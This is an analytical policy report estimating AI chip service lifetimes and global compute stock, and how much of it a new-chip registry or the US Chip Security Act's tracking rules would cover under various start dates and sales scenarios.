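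This evidence conflicts with the frequent claim that a busy GPU lasts three years at most. Goedecke traced the claim to an October 2024 post by an anonymous investor, who quoted an unnamed Google architect from what appears to have been a paid interview. In October 2025 the head of Google's AI infrastructure said the company was running seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization, which makes the architect's guess hard to believe.

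Amazon has since given the clearest statement about the A100. Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026) reports a February 2026 interview in which Garman said that AWS had never retired an A100 server, apart from failures. He added that they were completely sold out, because demand so far exceeded supply that customers took older chips too. He was promoting a product he sells, and he gave no figure for the failures. At the time, the oldest A100s were under six years old and the last ones Nvidia made were about two. His statement makes it very unlikely that cloud companies discard such chips after three years, but it doesn't show whether they will keep them for seven years or twelve.

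### How long a chip stays at the frontier

Epoch AI has measured how long commercial AI chips are used to train frontier models, which is the lifetime closest to what people mean when they call a chip obsolete. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training computation when it came out. For each type of chip, it measured the time from the chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. It left out chips that had trained a frontier model within the previous seven months, because developers might well use them for another. In 95% of cases, the gap between two frontier models trained on the same type of chip had been shorter than seven months.

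The five qualifying designs from the V100 onwards had a median frontier life of 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years. They date from a period when training was spread over more kinds of chips, and few designs trained more than a couple of leading models. Developers often publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it, so the true figures are slightly lower. Five designs are a small sample, but the result does not depend on financial accounts or sales claims.

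The median of 3.9 years at the frontier is counted from a design's release, whereas s concerns individual chips. Nvidia was still making A100s in 2024. By that median, an A100 delivered that year had almost no time left at the frontier, even though it was practically new.

A chip that has left the frontier may go on training smaller models for years. Epoch AI repeated the calculation for all the models it considers notable, whatever their size, and the longest gap between a chip's release and its last use rose to 6.5 years. (The median fell to 2.1 years, because the wider set includes unpopular chips that trained few models.)

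Frontier life is the right measure for judging whether a secret project could keep up with the leading companies on old hardware, but it is far too short to use as the value for s. A registry that treated every chip as gone after 3.9 years would omit chips that Amazon was renting to customers at full capacity.

### Where replaced chips go

Kshirsagar describes Nvidia's expected path for its chips as a cascade. Leading developers train models on a new chip until a better one arrives. The old chip then moves to inference, running finished models for users, and later to general scientific and business computing. Inference suits older chips because a company can divide the work among many separate machines, and demand for it comes from across the economy.

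He doubts that the cascade can support the prices that a five- or six-year depreciation life implies. The downstream market is much smaller than the market for new Nvidia chips, and each new generation lowers the price of older chips before the market has absorbed them. A buyer of used H100s also needs power, cooling and expertise, so the likely buyers are largely the same companies that want to sell. Even so, he expects older chips to sell at some price. The two sides disagree about how much the chips will fetch, which matters far more to shareholders than to a registry. If anything, lower prices make the registry's problem worse, because more people can afford a useful number of chips.

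The trade in used AI chips still seems small. Rajgopal calls the market thin and says that Meta never sells its used chips. Most old chips have probably stayed with their first owner and moved to lighter work. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and as long as they keep their old chips, an inspector would know whom to ask about them.

Cloud companies eventually retire old chips. Zeoli reports that Google shut down its last P100 rentals in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch by his count, and that Microsoft withdrew the V100 in September 2025, after eight years. Both had dropped the older K80 after about seven years. None of these chips was withdrawn because it had stopped working. In August 2025 Nvidia also ended support for the V100's generation in new versions of CUDA, the software programmers use to run its GPUs, though owners can keep using an older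 version.

A retired chip that still works can go to a recycler, who may destroy it, or to a dealer, who may resell it. Suppose a cloud company sells 5,000 A100s to a dealer, who splits them into lots for buyers in several countries. The cloud company's accounts give a combined value for servers and networking equipment, and may already value the chips at zero. Nvidia knows who it sold them to in 2021. The dealer knows the next buyer but has no general duty to report the sale. After one more resale, there may be nobody who has dealt with the authorities and knows where the chips are, even if everyone involved has obeyed the law. Smugglers can use the same route.

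A registry of new chips would not track resales of older ones, because the duty to report a change of owner applies only to registered chips. A government could close part of this gap by requiring dealers to register any AI chip they resell, whatever its age. Old chips that stayed with their first owner would remain unregistered, but they at least would not have passed to an unknown buyer.

### Choosing a value for s

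The surviving fraction counts chips that somebody could still use. Of these lifetimes, service life matches it most closely, because it covers all the years a chip is in use, including by later owners. Service life may be slightly too short, because the surviving fraction also counts working chips in storage. Physical life is the upper limit. The claim that owners replace AI chips within a few years is true for frontier training but not for the stock as a whole.

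Five years is a reasonable low value for the mean life of a chip. Amazon now uses five years in its accounts for some servers, and Epoch AI assumed a five-year mean when it estimated how many Nvidia chips were in operation. A life that short would fit a future in which electricity stays scarce, new chips are plentiful and owners scrap the chips they replace.

Seven years is the best middle estimate of how long an AI chip stays in use. Cloud companies withdrew older GPUs seven to nine years after launch, but many of those chips were installed well after launch and so had shorter working lives. A V100 installed in 2020, for example, had been in use for only five years when Microsoft withdrew that model. Some chips are then resold and used for several more years.

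The high value of ten years relies on the failure data. If owners have to replace only 1% or 2% of their GPUs a year, and even old ones earn more than they cost to run, owners have little reason to retire a chip sooner. This value is the most speculative because no large fleet of AI chips has yet lasted that long.

The following table gives s for each of these lives. It assumes that the stock of chips had been growing 3.3-fold a year before the registry opened and that the lives of individual chips have a standard deviation of 30% of the mean, the same proportion that Epoch AI used.

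| Mean service life | After 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 5 years | 91% | 77% | 56% | 32% | 4% |
| Middle: 7 years | 97% | 92% | 84% | 71% | 36% |
| High: 10 years | 99% | 98% | 95% | 91% | 76% |

The choice of estimate hardly matters for the first two years, but after five the high estimate leaves nearly three times as many untracked chips as the low one. If growth before the start date were 2.3-fold, the middle estimate after four years would be 79% instead of 84%. Confusing one kind of lifetime with another would change the result far more. With a mean of two and a half years, from Burry's range, the same calculation would leave fewer than 1% of the old chips after four years.

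Service life also depends on the supply of new chips after the registry opens. Owners have kept their A100s partly because they could not get enough better chips. If production slowed, or a government restricted it, owners would probably keep old chips longer. The high row would then become more realistic, at the same time as new chips were diluting the old ones more slowly.

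## Registries starting in 2023, 2027 and 2028, calculated from chip sales

A registry of new chips that opened in January 2023 would have covered almost four fifths of Nvidia's AI computing power by January 2025. One that opens in January 2027 could cover a slightly larger share by January 2029 and still leave dozens of times as much computing power unregistered as the 2023 registry would have, because so many more chips will already exist when it opens.

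### A start in January 2023

Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power each generation of Nvidia's data-center chips provided in each quarter up to the end of 2024. Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, provided 3% of the total in the first quarter of 2023, 33% at the end of that year and 77% at the end of 2024. Ampere, the generation that includes the A100, provided most of the rest.

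A registry would have covered slightly more than Hopper's share, because sellers would also have registered the Ampere chips they sold in 2023. The coverage formula uses only the stock at the start and at the end. Nvidia's chips could perform 8.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second at the end of 2022 and 3.9 × 10²¹ two years later. If every old chip still worked, those chips made up 22% of the later total, and the registry would have covered the other 78%. Had it started in January 2024, the untracked chips could have performed 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second, and coverage at the end of that year would have been 64%.

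| Date | Nvidia stock (operations per second) | Hopper's share | Coverage, start in January 2023 | Coverage, start in January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 0% | 0% | – |
| End of 2023 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 33% | 40% | 0% |
| End of 2024 | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 77% | 78% | 64% |

The registry would have looked disappointing after its first year, covering only 40% of the stock. Nvidia's quarterly H100 sales rose from about 57,000 to 422,000 during 2023, but they started so low that the stock grew by just two thirds that year. The stock then grew 2.7-fold in 2024.

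The 78% is slightly too low because it ignores retirement. Epoch AI subtracts chips from the total as they fail, using the five-year mean life. At the end of 2024, chips older than Hopper still provided 9.0 × 10²⁰ operations per second. At least 1.4 × 10²⁰ of that came from Ampere chips that entered service in 2023, which the registry would have recorded. That leaves at most 7.6 × 10²⁰ untracked, so accounting for two years of retirement raises coverage only to about 80%.

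These figures are estimates from incomplete information. Epoch AI started with publicly known AI clusters and the date each began operating, and calculated what their chips would have cost. Those costs equaled about 20% of Nvidia's revenue from data-center chips. Epoch AI assumed that the unknown buyers had bought the same mix of chips and scaled up the figures to match Nvidia's revenue. Its 90% confidence interval for the total at the end of 2024 is 3.6 × 10²¹ to 4.7 × 10²¹.

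A second set of estimates, based on chip sales, gives similar results. Epoch AI uses revenue and prices, rather than known clusters, to estimate that Nvidia sold 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2023 and 3.3 million in 2024. Adding these to the stock from before 2023 gives coverage of 84% for the earlier start and 63% for the later one. The two sets of estimates differ partly because the cluster estimates assume that a chip begins operating three months after its sale, whereas a registry would record it at the sale.

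A registry started in January 2023 would have left about 860,000 H100-equivalents untracked, before subtracting chips that failed. That is only slightly more than the largest single AI data center held in May 2026. A January 2024 start would have left 1.4 million untracked. Neither figure includes Google's TPUs. Epoch AI noted alongside its cluster estimates that TPUs might provide as much computing power as Nvidia's chips, which would double both figures, but its later sales data show a much smaller share for Google.

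### The stock at the start of 2027

The sales by all the large makers that Epoch AI had listed by late January 2026 add up to 18 million H100-equivalents since the beginning of 2022. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million after a disclosure by Amazon in March, which lowers the total to 17.3 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million and the same growth rate as Epoch AI, so it probably uses the same data and is not an independent check.

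After the Trainium correction, Nvidia made 66% of this computing power, Google 18%, Amazon 7%, AMD 6% and Huawei 4%. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers, so a registry that recorded only sales to outside customers could miss about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. To cover these chips, the rule would have to treat delivery to the company that designed them as a sale. Broadcom, an outside company, delivers Google's chips and could report those deliveries.

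The Nvidia and Google figures in this list stop around the end of October 2025, and the AMD figures stop a month earlier. If Nvidia and Google kept delivering at October's pace and AMD's fourth-quarter deliveries matched its third-quarter ones, the missing weeks add 2.6 million, bringing the stock to about 20 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's first release of the data, in early January, gave a lower figure of 15 million. That release also left out those weeks, and a revision later that month raised the estimated computing power of TPUs by 36%.

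Some of these numbers are much more reliable than others. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares these figures with its own estimates of 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The public estimate for Amazon was more than a million chips too high until the company disclosed its volumes. Outsiders can estimate the world total reasonably well, but even careful ones can be far off about a single maker. The maker's delivery records would show the actual number.

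Projecting the stock to January 2027 requires a growth rate, and the published rates seem to conflict. Epoch AI says total computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), but it got that rate by fitting a trend to the computing power sold in each quarter since 2022. The trend therefore averages the 2023 boom with the slower growth since, which Epoch AI puts at 2.5-fold a year.

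Adding up the sales by year shows how the growth of the stock has fallen towards that of sales:

| Year | Added (millions of H100-equivalents) | Stock at the end (millions) | Growth of additions | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 | – | – |
| 2024 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 2026 (estimate) | 35 | 55 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

The growth shown for 2024 is somewhat too high because the data leave out chips from before 2022 and include Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024. These gaps hardly matter by 2025. A projection from 2027 should assume growth of about 2.5 times a year, because the boom that raised the average to 3.3 is over. This lowers coverage after two years from 91% to about 85%.

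The estimate for 2026 is based on three growth rates that give similar results. If sales grew 2.5-fold, the stock will be about 53 million at the end of the year. If they grew 2.7-fold, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the growth of newly installed computing power in 2025, it will be 56 million. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year, which gives 52 million.

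*US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) supports a higher figure. It reports on Epoch AI's survey of more than 60 very large data centers as of July 2026, which together represented about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. That implies a total of 44 million, while sales suggest about 37 million for the same date. The survey included sites under construction, so the comparison may not be exact, but if 44 million was right, the stock will exceed 60 million by January. The projections below start from 55 million.

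Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. If those shares also hold for the stock of chips in January 2027, about 40 million of the 55 million chips are in the United States, within reach of a US law, and 5 or 6 million are in China.

A registry that had opened in January 2023 would now cover about 98% of the stock, leaving around a million H100-equivalents unregistered. If uncounted TPUs doubled that unregistered amount, coverage would be 97%. A registry that had opened in January 2025 would cover 88% and leave nearly 7 million unregistered, and one from January 2026 would cover 64% and leave 20 million. A registry that opens in January 2027 leaves 55 million unregistered.

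### January 2027 or January 2028

How fast coverage rises from then on depends on future sales, so the calculation uses three cases. In the fast case, sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year. In the slower case, they grow 1.5-fold a year. In the flat case, buyers add 35 million H100-equivalents every year, as in 2026. That is a decline from the last quarter of 2026, when sales are probably running at an annual rate of nearly 50 million. All three cases assume that sellers register every new chip and that chips last seven years on average, the middle estimate from the lifetime evidence.

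| Sales growth | Registry opens | Coverage, January 2029 | Untracked (millions) | Coverage, January 2030 | Untracked (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (2.5 a year) | January 2027 | 85% | 53 | 94% | 50 |
| | January 2028 | 61% | 140 | 85% | 136 |
| Slower (1.5 a year) | January 2027 | 71% | 53 | 83% | 50 |
| | January 2028 | 43% | 105 | 66% | 102 |
| Flat | January 2027 | 57% | 53 | 68% | 50 |
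| | January 2028 | 28% | 88 | 45% | 85 |

With a January 2027 start, 50 million H100-equivalents would still be untracked in January 2030 in all three cases. That is about thirty times the computing capacity of OpenAI's data centers, which Epoch AI put at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents by converting the power capacity OpenAI had disclosed.

Starting the registry in January 2028 instead of January 2027 also leaves out the chips sold in 2027, which number 87 million in the fast case, 52 million in the slower case and 35 million in the flat case. The ranking is reversed for coverage, which by January 2030 is 9 percentage points lower because of the delay in the fast case, 17 points lower in the slower case and 23 points lower in the flat case. Yet the chips that the delay leaves out in the fast case have more computing power than the world's whole stock at the end of 2026.

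Announcing the start date a year ahead would also give some buyers a reason to stock up before it. They might not be able to add much to total sales, because makers already sell all they can produce and the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits production. But buyers who wanted unregistered chips could outbid those who did not care, and a disproportionate share of the chips sold in 2027 would then go to the owners a registry is most needed for.

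The evidence for 2027 favors the fast case. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reports that Broadcom's AI chip revenue more than tripled over the year to its third quarter, and that its chief executive, Hock Tan, talked about the AI business possibly doubling in the next year. Twice the revenue would mean about 2.6 times the computing power if performance per dollar keeps doubling every two and a half years, which is Epoch AI's long-run estimate. But Broadcom is growing faster than the market, and doubling would be a slowdown for it. Epoch AI also sees some signs that growth in total sales is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. Nvidia reported no revenue from Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

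The fast case becomes hard to believe towards 2030, when the stock would reach 900 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculated that the first 15 million would draw more than 10 gigawatts. Even if chips keep becoming 40% more energy-efficient each year, 900 million would draw about 160 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data center uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, so the data centers would need more than 300 gigawatts, compared with tens of gigawatts at the end of 2025.

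Money may also limit growth. If performance per dollar improves at Epoch AI's long-run rate, buying 2.5 times as much computing power each year means nearly doubling spending every year, and companies' capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Performance per dollar improved much faster when Blackwell arrived, and if it keeps doubling every year, spending would have to rise by only a quarter a year. The most likely outcome is probably fast growth in 2027 followed by something closer to the slower case, which would put the coverage of a January 2027 registry between 83% and 94% by January 2030.

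Other errors affect the percentages less. If the stock in January 2027 is 65 million chips rather than 55 million, coverage after two years of fast growth falls from 85% to 83%. Raising the mean chip life from five years to ten increases the number of untracked chips in January 2030 from 42 million to 54 million, but changes coverage in the fast case by only about one point. Incomplete registration would have a larger effect. If sellers failed to register 5% of new chips, there would be about 43 million unregistered new chips by January 2030 in the fast case, nearly as many as the surviving old ones.

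### If chip production stops

In all these cases, coverage rises because factories keep making chips. The halt that Barnett describes would allow production to continue, with new chips going only to monitored data centers. A stricter halt might also stop production. A war or blockade around Taiwan could have almost the same effect without any decision about AI, because most of TSMC's plants are there.

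Suppose a registry opens in January 2027 and production stops a year later. Coverage then depends mostly on how many chips buyers added in that one year:

| Sales in 2027 | Coverage when production stops, January 2028 | January 2030 | January 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (87 million) | 62% | 63% | 67% |
| Slower (52 million) | 49% | 51% | 55% |
| Flat (35 million) | 39% | 41% | 45% |

In the fast case, coverage rises by only five points in four years, whereas with continued production it would have reached 94% after two years. It rises only because the unregistered chips are older and fail sooner. But about two thirds of them date from 2026, which makes them only a year older than the registered chips, so both groups wear out at almost the same time.

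About 50 million H100-equivalents would be untracked in January 2030 whether or not chip production had stopped. With continued fast growth, they would be several generations behind and make up 6% of the world's computing power. If production had stopped, they would make up 37%. Shavit expected old chips to matter less over time because newer ones would outclass them, but after a stop there would be no newer chips.

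With no replacements for sale, owners would also keep their chips longer. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. A ban on training would not necessarily reduce that demand, since people could keep using existing models. If the mean life of chips rose to ten years, coverage in the fast case would rise only from 62% in January 2028 to 63% in January 2032, and 50 million H100-equivalents would still be untracked.

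Once chip production stops, delaying a registry of new chips any further makes no difference, because there are no new chips to register. A government without a registry would then have to find all the existing chips, whereas one that had started earlier would only have to find those that sellers had not registered.

The likely date of a halt therefore matters as much as the growth rate. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments halted development at that point, a registry that opened in January 2027 would have had only months to grow, and one planned for January 2028 would not have opened. With sales on the fast path, the 2027 registry would cover about 21% of the stock at the beginning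 of April, 38% in July and 51% in October.

January 2027 is also less than a month away, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that setting up a registry could take most of a year, so even opening one in July 2027 would be quick. A registry opened then would leave 89 million H100-equivalents untracked at the start. If production continued, coverage would reach 38% by January 2028 and 76% by January 2029.

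Forecasts of this kind can be wrong by years. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is two years too early and sales keep growing fast, a registry started in January 2027 would cover 94% of the stock at a halt in January 2030, and one started in January 2028 would cover 85%. If the forecast is right, the 2027 registry would cover part of the stock at the halt and the 2028 registry would cover none.

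## A rule for newly exported chips: the US Chip Security Act

The projections for 2027 and 2028 assumed that sellers would register every new AI chip in the world. The US Chip Security Act, the bill closest to creating such a record, would apply only to chips outside the United States, which provide about 28% of the world's AI computing power. Its sponsors wrote it to stop smuggling to China, not to prepare for a halt. But the coverage formula still applies, because the bill would make companies account for the chips they ship abroad from a certain date onward. The share of new chips that enter the record, p, would be much lower than in the projections, and 20% is a reasonable estimate.

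### Where the bill stands

Members of the House introduced the bill as H.R. 3447 in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a companion bill, S. 1705, the same month. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on March 26, 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but the sponsor's press release (Huizenga, in *UNANIMOUS*) gave a count of 42 to 0. The bill's action log, reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, gives the same count. Voice votes are not counted, so the committee must have held a recorded vote, though it may have held a voice vote as well.

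The log lists no vote by the full House. In June 2026 the sponsor, Bill Huizenga of Michigan, turned the text into an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its defense bill on July 22 (Picon 2026, *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language*). But House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists only one floor amendment by Huizenga, and it concerns missile technology for Australia and Britain, so the chip text apparently did not pass the House that way.

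The Act got a second chance in the negotiations over the final defense bill. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott supported the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A day later, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Act and two other export-control bills, and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Before his approval was widely known, the head of an advocacy group estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the measures would pass, in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The odds are probably better now. As of December 5, the Act is not law, and the negotiators could change its wording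 before the final vote.

### What the June 2026 text requires

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) identifies chips by their place on the US export control list. It covers advanced chips, the computers that contain them and close equivalents, but only if their makers design or market them for data centers. It does not cover gaming cards, ordinary central processors or network switches.

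Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered chip that is "exported, reexported, or in-country-transferred" to or within a foreign country. The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country Commerce adds.

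Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. As introduced, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) gave Commerce 180 days and required every chip to be "outfitted with" location verification before export. A redraft two months later, House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed a year and changed "outfitted with" to "secured by". By June 2026, location verification was one of several options. An exporter could instead rely on periodic audits at the customer's site, or on periodic statements by a US-headquartered company that it still controls and can account for all its chips. Commerce could also accept any other method it finds convincing and set different requirements for different regions and companies.

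These options differ greatly in their usefulness to a registry. An audit has to start from a list of chips, but a statement that every chip is accounted for may reassure Commerce without giving it one. American cloud companies would probably choose the statement for their data centers abroad.

Under a separate clause, Commerce "may" keep a record of covered chips with the location and current user of each, and may demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, distributes or guards chips bound for other countries. CBO expects companies to have this information at hand and the cost to stay below $214 million a year. The clause does not require Commerce to keep the record. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blogger's critique of the version that passed the committee, argues that it should, because the record could later help to verify a treaty.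 Rehman has no legal training, but the text supports reading the record as optional. If Commerce never uses the power, p is zero for any central record, however carefully exporters track their own chips.

The duty to report a diversion has also become weaker. A version from August 2025 (House Rules Committee, 2025) placed a duty of notification on companies with an export license or other authorization. The committee's March 2026 text, which Rehman quotes, required Commerce's final rule to include a duty to report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. Under the June text, the rule "may include" such a duty, and Commerce must first ask the public which kinds of companies it should apply to. It is therefore not yet known whether anyone would have to report a missing chip, or who would do so. A company that only fabricates chips, such as TSMC, would not have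 to provide a mechanism.

Commerce would have 210 days from enactment to report on the available mechanisms, 270 days to propose a rule and a year to finish it. If the president signs the defense bill in late December 2026, the final rule would be due in late December 2027, just before the January 2028 start already calculated. Commerce may finish sooner, and it may waive any of the requirements if it tells Congress 30 days ahead and shows that they unduly burden American companies in competition with foreign ones. Stronger mechanisms could take until the end of 2030, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and another two to require them.

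CBO estimates that carrying out the Act would take ten more employees and cost $12 million through 2031. These employees would write rules, process licenses and look for unlicensed exporters. Shavit's scheme has 230 inspectors, far more than ten, so exporters and their customers would do nearly all the checking under the Act.

### Older chips that change hands abroad

The Act does not exclude chips by date of manufacture, as a strict new-chip registry would. A chip comes under the rule if it is shipped or changes user after the rule takes effect, and US export law defines these events broadly. A reexport includes a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. The A100, which the United States stopped Nvidia from selling freely to China in 2022, is a useful test case.

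| What happens to an A100 after the rule takes effect | Does it need a mechanism? |
|---|---|
| A company in Singapore keeps using it | No |
| The company sells it to another user in Singapore | Yes, as an in-country transfer |
| The company sells it to a buyer in Thailand | Yes, as a reexport |
| An American cloud company sells it to a buyer in Brazil | Yes, as an export |
| An American cloud company sells it to another American company | No |

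The Act would cover part of the second-hand trade. An old chip could meet the requirement without new parts, because an audit or a company's statement is enough. Enforcement would be harder, since a dealer in Singapore who resells to a buyer in a neighboring country may never have dealt with the US Commerce Department.

The clause on records may extend even further. It lets Commerce verify the owner and location of any covered chip that "has been exported", again without a date. Read literally, this includes chips that left the United States years before the Act. The power to demand information is narrower because it concerns chips "being exported". Commerce might therefore be allowed to check an older chip but unable to require anyone to disclose its location.

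### How a chip can prove where it is

Of the options in the bill, the one that critics dispute most is a timed exchange of messages. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the method with the help of Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip. The chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways:

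greatest possible distance = 150 km × delay in milliseconds

Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip that should be in southern Malaysia. A reply after 3 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 450 kilometers of the server. If the chip were in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometers away, the reply would take at least 17 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a chip cannot appear closer than it is unless somebody has copied its secret key. A slow reply does not prove where the chip is, since an overloaded network may have caused the delay. The method also does not reveal the chip's exact location or the data it is processing.

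The scheme does not need new chips. Researchers have demonstrated it on the H100, and according to Transformer, IAPS estimated that the necessary update to the chips' built-in software could cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months. The scheme would also need 100 to 500 servers near the world's large data centers. At about $25,000 a year each, these would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and the upper figure is the price of fewer than 400 H100s.

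Nvidia announced its own monitoring software in December 2025. Customers could choose to install it, starting with the Blackwell generation of chips. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require its neocloud customers (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the program, now called Fleet Intelligence. Faisal reports that it can track processors for US government audits.

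Customers install the program themselves, so unlike a registry of new chips, it can cover chips that Nvidia has already sold, if it supports that model. If Nvidia applies the requirement to GPUs its customers already have, some of the untracked chips could enter a record without anyone reselling or replacing them. That share would be small, because the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power are not neoclouds, and much of the rest is in the United States or China. An owner who wants to hide chips can also disconnect them, although a record that includes those chips would still show their last recorded location.

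### Arguments for and against the bill

Supporters argue that export controls cannot work if nobody checks where the chips go. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had secretly reached China within three months. A week before the committee vote, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, but on December 3, 2026, he acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Action Alert* (2026), from the advocacy group FDD Action, presents the bill as bipartisan national security legislation, and the bill's sponsors do come from both parties.

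The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has opposed the bill from early on. In July 2025 it joined other industry groups in a letter that called the tracking requirements burdensome and asked for a full review of technical feasibility first. In March 2026 the association described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could of course track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

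Foster's account of a private conversation would be weak evidence by itself, because he wants the bill to pass. Nvidia's own conduct is stronger evidence, because a company that makes foreign customers install tracking software can hardly claim that tracking is infeasible. The objection also applies much more to the 2025 text than to the current one, under which exporters could comply through audits. Some critics said that changing a chip's architecture takes two or three years, but the June text doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes for location verification. A rule that did depend on new hardware would start later and cover a smaller share of chips at first.

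Nvidia's commercial objection is harder to answer. It fears that foreign customers will distrust chips that an American agency can track. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of its processors, and Nvidia responded that its chips contain no kill switches or back doors and that both are bad ideas. The Act requires neither, and the June text explicitly avoids directing Commerce to require a kill switch. Customers in Indonesia or the Gulf may still prefer chips without an American record. Transformer notes that Huawei remains far behind in quality and quantity, which limits how many buyers could switch for now. The record would not cover the chips of those who did, so switching would reduce its coverage as well as Nvidia's revenue.

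Rehman, by contrast, objects that the bill is too weak. Audits need only be periodic, and an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Nuclear inspectors add unannounced visits to scheduled ones for this reason. Commerce could require unannounced audits in its rule, but the bill does not require it to.

### What share of new chips the rule would cover

No official estimate of p exists, but figures from Epoch AI give a rough one. Chips that stay in the United States lower p the most. They account for 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022, and the June text does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to them.

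Chips made in China come next, because US export law has little power over a chip that a Chinese company designs, makes and sells at home. Huawei accounts for about 4% of the computing power sold since 2022 and 6% of the 2025 total. Transformer mentions reported plans to triple China's output of AI chips in 2026. Since world sales probably grew 2.7-fold in the same year, tripling output would raise China's share of new chips only from 6% to a little under 7%.

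Smuggling is the least certain of the three. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, or 1.5% to 8% of the roughly 20 million that existed then. The $1 billion in the Financial Times investigation would have bought at most 29,000 H100s at their release price, or about 120,000 a year if the trade continued at that pace. That fits the lower half of Epoch AI's range better, though one investigation is unlikely to have found all the smuggling.

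| | Share of new computing power |
|---|---|
| All new AI chips | 100% |
| Chips that stay in the United States | −72% |
| Chips made in China | −4% to −6% |
| Smuggled chips | −1.5% to −8% |
| Chips the rule would cover | 14% to 23% |

The middle of this range is a little below 20%. Subtracting all the smuggled chips is slightly too strict, though, because many leave legally and disappear later. The record would show such a chip's last confirmed location and who was responsible for it, so a government could start looking from there. A p of 20% allows for some of these cases.

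Smuggled chips are a large share of the chips this rule is meant for, even though they are a small share of the world's stock. At the end of 2025, about 4.6 million H100-equivalents from makers within reach of US law were outside the United States. If all the smuggled chips were among these, they made up between 6% and 35% of the total.

Because coverage cannot exceed p, the Act would leave about 80% of the world's stock outside the record even after every older chip had retired. In the first years coverage would be lower still. With a start in January 2028 and the same three sales cases as before, it would be:

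| Sales growth | Coverage, January 2029 | Coverage, January 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (2.5 a year) | 12% | 17% |
| Slower (1.5 a year) | 9% | 13% |
| Flat | 6% | 9% |

If a tenth of the older chips abroad, those from before the start date, were resold each year, coverage in January 2029 would be about one percentage point higher in the fast case. The used market still seems too small for even that many resales.

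The estimate of p depends mostly on where buyers put new chips. If the American share of new chips fell from 72% to 60%, p would rise to about 32%. If Chinese makers took another 5% of the world market from American exports, p would fall to about 15%.

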